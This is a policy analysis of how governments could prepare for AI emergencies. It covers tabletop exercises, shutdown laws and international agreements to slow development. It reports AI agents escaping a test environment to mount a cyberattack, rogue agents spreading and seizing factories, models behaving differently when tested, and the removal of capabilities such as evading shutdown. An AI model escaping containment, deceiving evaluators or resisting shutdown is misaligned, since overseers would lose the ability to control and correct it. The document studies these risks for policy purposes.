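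The decisive-only rule produced a very different order. Containing a deployed model came first, meeting the rule in 32 per cent of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation met it in only 4 per cent. If these percentages cover all 28 scenarios, they represent nine scenarios and one scenario respectively.

Coordination helps a little in almost every crisis but rarely ends one. Bringing the right officials together may help them decide how to stop an AI system, but it doesn't stop the system itself. Containment, such as cutting off a deployed model, is useless in many scenarios, for instance when the dangerous copy is running somewhere else, but it can end the crisis where it works. Coordination therefore rates higher than containment if partial help counts, but lower if only decisive help does.

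The agreement among the other four rules is weaker evidence than it seems. All four accept capabilities that help only partly, so they were likely to favour the same broadly useful measures. A government that relied on these rules alone could set up an excellent crisis committee but still be unable to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

The pilot also suggests that responding to loss of control would be especially demanding. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the set "may effectively hold nothing". This probably goes too far, because the gate allows only a yes or a no, and a partial response might still save lives or gain time in a real emergency. But their conclusion is a useful warning against buying one impressive capability and neglecting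 the others it depends on.

Governments would also find it harder to improvise in a loss of control than in other crises. Raters judged that in 62 per cent of pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability and couldn't produce it in time without preparation. The figure for cyber threats was 36 per cent, because existing institutions could handle more of the work.

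All these numbers are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Rating the full list once would take 1,820 judgements (65 × 28), and several raters would be better than one. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and the ranking tentative. The method also doesn't specify triggers, so a government can use it to decide what to have ready but not when to start paying for it.

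Even so, two of their recommendations are cheap and don't depend on the numbers. One is that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis. The other is that they check whether they already have reliable contacts at AI companies, software vendors and allied regulators.

### What officials could not do in rehearsals

RAND has used tabletop exercises to find out what officials would need in an AI crisis. Participants in its "Day After AGI" series play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

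The four groups had 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior leaders, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were at the time of the exercise.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and haven't communicated with anyone.

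The players struggled most with attribution, because the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it in the same week.

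They also lacked a practical way to contain the rogue agents. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, which critical infrastructure to disconnect first, or how much harm their own emergency measures would do. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

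The participants most wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan written beforehand. In every run they also wanted backup systems, a way to attack the rogue agents, and a back channel to China set up in advance. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other.

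They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Chatham House similarly suggests that international bodies could adapt their existing crisis arrangements to AI without waiting for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its procedures to financial shocks caused by AI.

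The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would find confusing, but they can't show which measures would work. The designers decided that the AI had already spread worldwide, which largely explains why the players found it so hard to stop. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the requested capabilities available, which would be a better test of their value.

A different scenario led to different requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government that had rehearsed only the robot attack could easily have overlooked this need, which supports rehearsing a wide range of scenarios.

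### What the companies have rehearsed

AI companies hold exercises of their own, but the ones Axios revealed in October 2026 were mainly about politics. Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might revolt after a catastrophe. They expected this to be a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

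Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, the executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

This shows that the companies understand the advantage of having a plan ready. If Congress has no plan of its own when a disaster comes, it may have to start from the companies' drafts. The companies may also have prepared for containment, since OpenAI's description of its exercises is broad enough to include it.

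Governments and companies have also held joint exercises on more practical questions. In June 2024, US cyber officials met at a Microsoft office to simulate an attack on an AI-enabled system (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In April 2026, the US Army brought in executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies for its second AI exercise because it wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

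These exercises help officials and executives get to know each other before a crisis. But defending a network or an AI system from attackers is different from stopping a company's own model after it has escaped. Stopping an escaped model would require the company to share embarrassing information quickly and perhaps shut down a valuable product, and rehearsing that response would be more useful.

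### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Critics of emergency planning object that governments prepare for the last threat, or for the one they find easiest to imagine. Britain's experience with COVID-19 is a strong example. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official inquiry, found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although in 2019 many people at home and abroad thought it was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

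The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials planned for half the population to develop symptoms and for 2.5 per cent of those people to die. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy was largely about coping with deaths on this scale and gave too little attention to preventing them. Britain also had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand quickly. When the coronavirus arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy.

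The 2011 strategy was supposed to be flexible enough for other kinds of pandemic, so people who plan for AI have reason to doubt a promise of flexibility until someone tests it. Britain had also held exercises, but the inquiry found that officials failed to learn enough from them. The lessons from RAND's exercises could also go unused if nobody funds the capabilities that the participants requested.

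The July attack is a small example of how a real AI incident can differ from the one rehearsed. It came just over a year after the first RAND exercises, but it involved no robots and killed nobody, so a plan for disabling dangerous vehicles would have been useless. Hugging Face also did not need to identify the attacker to stop the intrusion, although the players had treated attribution as essential for the national response.

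Planners reply that Britain's mistake was to prepare for too narrow a range of threats, and that the remedy is better preparation. Hallett agrees. She recommends that governments consider many scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case, and regularly invite outsiders to challenge their assumptions. She also recommends that governments hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish what they learned within three months of each civil emergency exercise. She concludes that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost.

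Hallett's report also supports planning by capability. A large testing and tracing system would have reduced the danger from the coronavirus, even though nobody had predicted that particular virus. She argues that governments should consider their own capabilities when they assess a risk, because the same disease is less dangerous to a country that can contain it.

This reply is persuasive for general emergency capabilities. A clear leader, trusted contacts at the companies, secure communications and backup systems would be useful in a cyberattack, a biological emergency or a loss of control, and most of them would be worth having even if the forecasts are wrong. The reply is less persuasive for measures that might stop an AI system, because the right measures depend on where the model is running, who controls the computers and whether other copies exist. A government could still prepare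 the wrong ones.

Regular revision would reduce that risk, but plans for AI emergencies would need revising much more often than public health plans. Britain left its influenza strategy unchanged for more than eight years, and even an exercise every three years would be too infrequent for AI. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to review their scenarios whenever events reach a signpost agreed in advance. The July attack would have been a good reason for such a review.

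## The case for a legal power to stop a dangerous model

A government could prepare well for an AI emergency and still lack the legal power to stop the model that caused it. Supporters of such a power want legislators to decide in advance who may block or shut down a model, and on what grounds.

Supporters' main argument is that a company may disagree with officials about the danger. Voluntary commitments are of little use then, because the company can reinterpret or withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders in September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

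A law would also apply to every company in the country. Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected careless rivals to overtake it, and that worry is much smaller if the rivals have to obey the same rule. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, applies this reasoning to independent monitors, which he wants the law to require inside all AI companies.

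Supporters also argue that a government with no legal power to stop a dangerous model will improvise one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later the government used export controls against two Anthropic models. By October the administration was running a system that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

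The American government is already delaying and restricting models, so part of the question for Congress is whether the government should do this under written rules. Companies can hardly obey unpublished rules or challenge them in court. Even people who distrust the government have good reason to support a written law, since a well-drafted power has more limits than an improvised one.

The position assumes that legislators have months to pass a law and that officials will later have hours to use it. If an emergency comes before the law passes, the work on it will have helped little. Amodei worried in June that the policy steps then under way were at least a year behind the technology.

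### The main designs

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published its design in September 2025. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that voluntary safeguards were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted Britain's planned AI bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The government had not announced the bill's scope or a date for consultation when Whittaker wrote. A British order might also affect only British users of an American model, much as Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT affected only users in Italy.

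Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable based on those tests. Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, because it feared that rules written before the risks were clear would miss the real dangers.

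California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 but revived the idea in an order of 18 September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement. On 7 December, state legislators introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

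*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three broad proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, in the version revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
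- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

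Microsoft proposed in December that legislation authorise increasingly strong measures. Officials would begin by requiring more information, testing, safeguards or monitoring. If that wasn't enough, they could restrict access to compute or bring the technology under stronger public control.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Trigger | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
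| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Recommendation for a UK bill | British government | An acute incident | Disclosure, specific actions, limits on access |
| Amodei | Proposal | US government, after third-party tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Blocking or reversing a release |
| California | Recommendations, followed by bills | State government | An emergency | Immediate shutdown |
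| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Homeland Security | Capability for "catastrophic harm" | Shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Commerce Department | A finding that the model is dangerous | Blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Commerce Department | Any planned release of an advanced model | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or "serious and immediate danger" | Blocking a release or halting a model |
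| Microsoft | Proposal | Governments | Rising risk | Steps from more information up to compute limits |

### Who decides, for how long, and who checks

Most of the federal designs give the decision to the Commerce Department, which already has a testing centre. But staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters more once the department can stop a product, because a president could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the administration, or withhold it to protect a friendly one.

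Amodei would reduce this risk by separating the assessment from the decision and limiting the power to the four named risks. Officials could not then block a model because they disliked its political answers, for example. He asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but doesn't say what form it should take. MONITOR and FRONTIER also rely on independent organisations for testing, while under SAFE the government would do it. Independent testing makes it harder for officials to invent a danger, but in an emergency, waiting for the report could use up most of the time available.

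The designs are much less developed on how long an order would last. A company that is refused approval for a release can fix the problem and apply again, but an emergency shutdown has no such natural end. The announcement of SAFE, Microsoft's summary and Amodei's essay give no maximum length for an order. Perez found the same weakness in existing law.

How a shutdown order would be reviewed is only slightly clearer. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes a policy director at the research group LawAI, who says California's report has detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. When a review happens matters at least as much as whether it happens.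 If a court has to approve the order first, the damage may be done before it rules. If the court takes a year to hear an appeal, a company that was wrongly shut down may not survive to win it. Officials should probably be allowed to act at once, but have to justify the order to a judge within days.

The company must also be able to carry out the order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a trade publication for risk managers, calls a shutdown only a "paper control" if nobody can execute it or nobody has worked out its effects on other systems. California would therefore combine its shutdown power with verified containment procedures. Microsoft proposes a tested "safety brake" that would let someone outside a high-consequence system pause, isolate or terminate it.

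### Approval before release and orders after it

Approval before release requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before anyone outside the company can use it. Blocking the model at this stage doesn't disrupt hospitals or businesses, because none of them depend on it yet. For an open-weight model, this is also the last real chance to stop it, since no order can recall downloaded copies.

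But approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. A model may behave differently when it is being watched, and users often find weaknesses that the testers missed. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports, for instance, that the June order against Anthropic came after researchers had found ways around its models' safeguards. A model can also become more dangerous after approval if somebody steals its weights or connects it to powerful new tools.

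An emergency order lets officials act on what a model does in the real world, whether or not it passed its tests. However, they may not have good evidence until the harm has begun. Also, if AI systems gradually take over the work of building their successors, the danger may not become "serious and immediate" on any particular day, even though the change over a year is enormous.

The two powers therefore make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well, and a law with only one would have obvious gaps. MONITOR's main tool is approval, and the Kill Switch Act provides for emergency orders. SAFE has both, and it also addresses gradual danger by letting the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into developing them. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

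### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work before any release, is the hardest case for these laws. For example, a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the model behind the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Several proposals try to close this gap. Under SAFE, evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment, and ARI and its co-signatories ask for the same. California's recommendations also cover training and development. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), one of the state's new bills, SB 27, would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research and would limit the compute used for such research.

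Even these rules might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents broke out during a test. Evaluators have to run a model to find out what it will do, so a law that requires more testing also has to require secure test environments. California's containment procedures could help if they apply to test environments as strictly as to finished products.

It is also hard to decide when internal deployment begins. A company may produce many versions of a model during training, and its researchers may use some of them within hours. A government that had to approve every version would need a very large staff or would slow research considerably. Some supporters want that slowdown. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 partly because it could seriously slow progress, although a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill for fear that officials would implement it badly. Legislators who want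 only to stop dangerous models would do better to require approval when a model crosses a capability threshold or gets access to important systems.

An emergency order could reach an internal model without any of these definitions, but officials would first have to know that the model was misbehaving. If the model had no outside users, they would depend on the company, a victim or an evaluator to tell them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would require companies to report serious incidents. The revised FRONTIER Act would also add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Microsoft's proposal to protect companies that share near misses seems more likely to reveal problems. SAFE's evaluators would not need to wait for a report.

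### Are the triggers too vague?

A common objection is that officials cannot apply a trigger such as "imminent catastrophe" consistently. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and SAFE's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the public summaries don't explain what evidence would meet them. The person with the authority would have to interpret these terms under pressure, probably with incomplete information. Depending on how cautious they are, they might do nothing or shut down a model over a rumour.

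The obvious remedy is a numerical threshold, which Anthropic proposed in a draft bill it circulated among lawmakers in October 2026. The bill would have let the government act only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. It would also have made the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Other critics accused the company of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

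The numbers make the draft more precise, but applying it still requires most of the same judgement. Somebody has to estimate how many people a model might kill, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. A high threshold also rules out action on early warnings. The July attack was probably the clearest warning anyone had received, but it killed nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it fell below the threshold.

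Legislators could do better with triggers based on observable events. Bureau of AI suggests several for companies' internal use, including a model acting outside its test environment and a model producing deceptive outputs. A government could adopt similar triggers without treating each one as proof of a catastrophe. For example, it might demand logs immediately if a model escaped its test environment, and order a shutdown if the model then attacked another company.

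Microsoft's proposal for graduated measures would let officials start with steps that do little damage if they prove unnecessary, so those steps could reasonably require less evidence. An unnecessary demand for information wastes some of the company's staff time, whereas an unnecessary shutdown may cut customers off from a service they rely on.

Expiry dates would limit the damage from the larger mistakes. For example, a shutdown order could lapse after three days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. A mistaken order would still be expensive, but it couldn't continue for months simply because nobody wanted to admit the error. The official who signed it would also know that someone would soon examine the evidence.

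These safeguards largely answer the fear of wrongful shutdowns, but the missing time limits suggest that legislators may not include them. The safeguards do much less to stop officials from waiting too long. In an attack as fast as July's, a regulator that went through every step could finish too late. A law should therefore let officials go straight to a shutdown when the evidence is strong. It should also let an order expire only if somebody has checked that the danger is over, or has openly decided that the evidence for it was too weak.

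### How fast the law is moving

Congress has been slow to act. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 29 September, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

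The proposals have changed much faster. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Seven weeks later they introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with audits and incident reporting for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, all three of the main proposals would have kept stronger state laws in place, and SAFE would even have limited the speed of development. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

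None of the bills in Congress is close to becoming law. Those that haven't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. California may well pass such a law first. Newsom's officials took two months to turn his order into recommendations, legislators introduced bills less than three weeks later, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

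Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the draft became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait." Until then, the secretary could have the power to halt a model without most of the new standards and testing that are supposed to show when a halt is justified.

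## The case for an international agreement to slow or halt development

A national law can stop only the models within that nation's reach. If American officials refuse to approve a dangerous model, a developer in another country may build something similar a few months later. Supporters of an international agreement also doubt that blocking models one at a time would be enough, because they think development itself is dangerous, especially once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A company or country that stops alone does little to reduce that danger, since others overtake it and may be less careful, so any limit needs to apply to all of them.

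Governments need to prepare an agreement to slow or halt AI development in advance. They would have to agree on what to limit and how to check on each other, and engineers would have to develop some of the equipment for these checks. This could take years, but a decision to slow down might have to take effect within days.

The long preparation time is an obvious weakness. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents behind the July attack could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the first real emergency could come long before the means to slow or halt development are ready. Supporters can only reply that this is a reason to start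 preparing now.

Public debate often treats three proposals as one: building the means to slow down, setting a speed limit on self-improvement, and halting development. People who back one may reject another. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wants a speed limit, but his November essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, signed the same statement and endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

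### Building the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* notes that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need more time, but nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier.

They ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later.

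The statement does not specify what these tools would be. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says they might include, for example, chips that report where and how people are using them. Such chips do not yet exist at scale.

The list of signatories eventually grew to 1,386 employees of frontier companies. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. A copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July 2026, when it had 1,134 names, shows where most of them worked:

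| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All others | 18 |

Nearly half of the list came from Anthropic, a much smaller company than Google. The list is good evidence of concern among people who build frontier models in the West, but it provides almost no information about developers in China, whose cooperation an international effort would need.

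OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Support from management makes officials in Washington more likely to consider the request. It may also help explain why the request is so mild, since a company can endorse research into ways to slow or halt development without giving up anything. The signatories' own comments vary more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

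### Amodei's ladder and the speed limit

Amodei's September essay sets out several levels of agreement that world leaders could sign, ranked by how feasible he thinks they are. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three:

1. **A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI.** Countries would agree not to use AI to make biological weapons, for example, or let users do so. Amodei considers this the most feasible.
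2. **Testing before release.** The United States and its adversaries would agree to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body. He expects this to be more difficult.
3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** He considers this harder still.

The order makes sense given what each government would give up. Few governments would openly defend a right to AI-made bioweapons, so a ban would require little sacrifice. Joint testing might require them to reveal something about their most valuable models. A speed limit would restrict the technology they hope will put them ahead. Amodei has begun with the easiest level by asking the UN Security Council in September to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

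The easiest agreement to reach, a ban on AI bioweapons, would also do the least to slow AI development, because a country could comply fully while automating all of its AI research. Starting with easier agreements helps slow development only if they build enough trust and experience to make a limit on its speed possible.

Amodei argues that slowing AI self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. However, a country that secretly kept a few extra missiles gained little, because the other side could still retaliate, whereas a country that secretly broke a limit on self-improvement might gain a lead that kept growing. Any deal would therefore depend heavily on verification. It would also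 need terms that China could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

In November, Amodei proposed that national legislation set a speed limit on AI development, which gives some idea of how an international limit might work. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

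The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six such waits would total 84 days. With the legal wait, the total would be 360 to 540 days, roughly 12 to 18 months.

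Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models safer. On Häggström's assumption, the legal wait could reach the lower end of that range, but the voluntary one would fall far short. Both totals probably overstate the real delay, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

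### A halt

Two proposals go further and would stop the most dangerous development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published one of them, a draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The agreement is intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so without risking human extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

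Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The limit on scale is easier to enforce, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Research is much harder to police, because a small team can discover a more efficient training method without a large data centre. But a limit on scale alone would gradually become less effective, since better methods would let developers build the same dangerous model with less compute. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the countries would not trust each other.

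The other proposal is an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The ban covers any system that meets one of two tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
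- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, which should include models that companies never release. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

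A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The first test may be too broad for a ban on future superintelligence. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that frontier laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. A court could therefore find that the next generation of models, or even the current one, was illegal. The second test fits the danger better, but nobody can run it safely, because that would mean letting a system try to overthrow a government. Both tests also depend on what a model can do, which developers may learn only after training it.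 The limit on training scale in the draft by Scher and colleagues would apply before the model existed.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. But its ban and pause would take effect without waiting for other countries to join, so the United States would be stopping alone until they did. Advocates of a coordinated slowdown say nobody can safely do that. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

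According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group believes that people can't prevent it forever but can slow research enough for the world to prepare.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

None of these agreements looks politically possible now. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Leaders would then have little time to negotiate, so diplomats should write the agreements beforehand.

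According to Chatham House, governments in a crisis tend to carry out existing plans and seldom create entirely new forms of governance. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had led the drafting of a text years before there was enough political support, so countries could adopt it fairly quickly once that support existed.

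An agreement of this kind would need three things:

- Countries would settle its core in advance, including its scope, its main obligations, the exact wording and how to put it into practice.
- The text would come in separate parts, so that leaders could choose those that fitted the crisis and amend them later.
- Existing national and international bodies would be ready to monitor and enforce it.

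Countries could also agree on red lines that trigger particular measures. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, governments might have to start sharing reports of such threats. This would let them respond to one kind of danger without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty.

The Kigali example supports the claim that a finished draft saves time, but the conditions were favourable. The amendment extended a treaty that countries had followed for decades, and no government expected refrigerants to determine the outcome of its rivalry with another country. Countries also took up the draft without a sudden emergency. AI negotiators would have no equivalent treaty to extend, and they would be asking countries to give up something of far greater military value.

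Chatham House would also leave complex questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until countries formally approve the text. That makes drafting easier and would probably work for a ban on AI bioweapons. It is less suitable for a halt, because countries would disagree mostly about enforcement. A draft is also not enough if a speed limit depends on special chips, which somebody has to make and install before the crisis.

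### Could the crisis come too late?

Critics can object that a strategy based on a crisis works only if the crisis is bad enough to change leaders' minds but mild enough to leave them able to act. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, it will be too late for an agreement. A smaller incident may not persuade anyone. Amodei observes that the July attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

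Supporters of advance drafting reply that countries can write texts, open private channels and agree on red lines now, rather than waiting for a disaster. This work would also be useful if political support arrived without one. A frightening event can also change policy without being a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a nuclear war.

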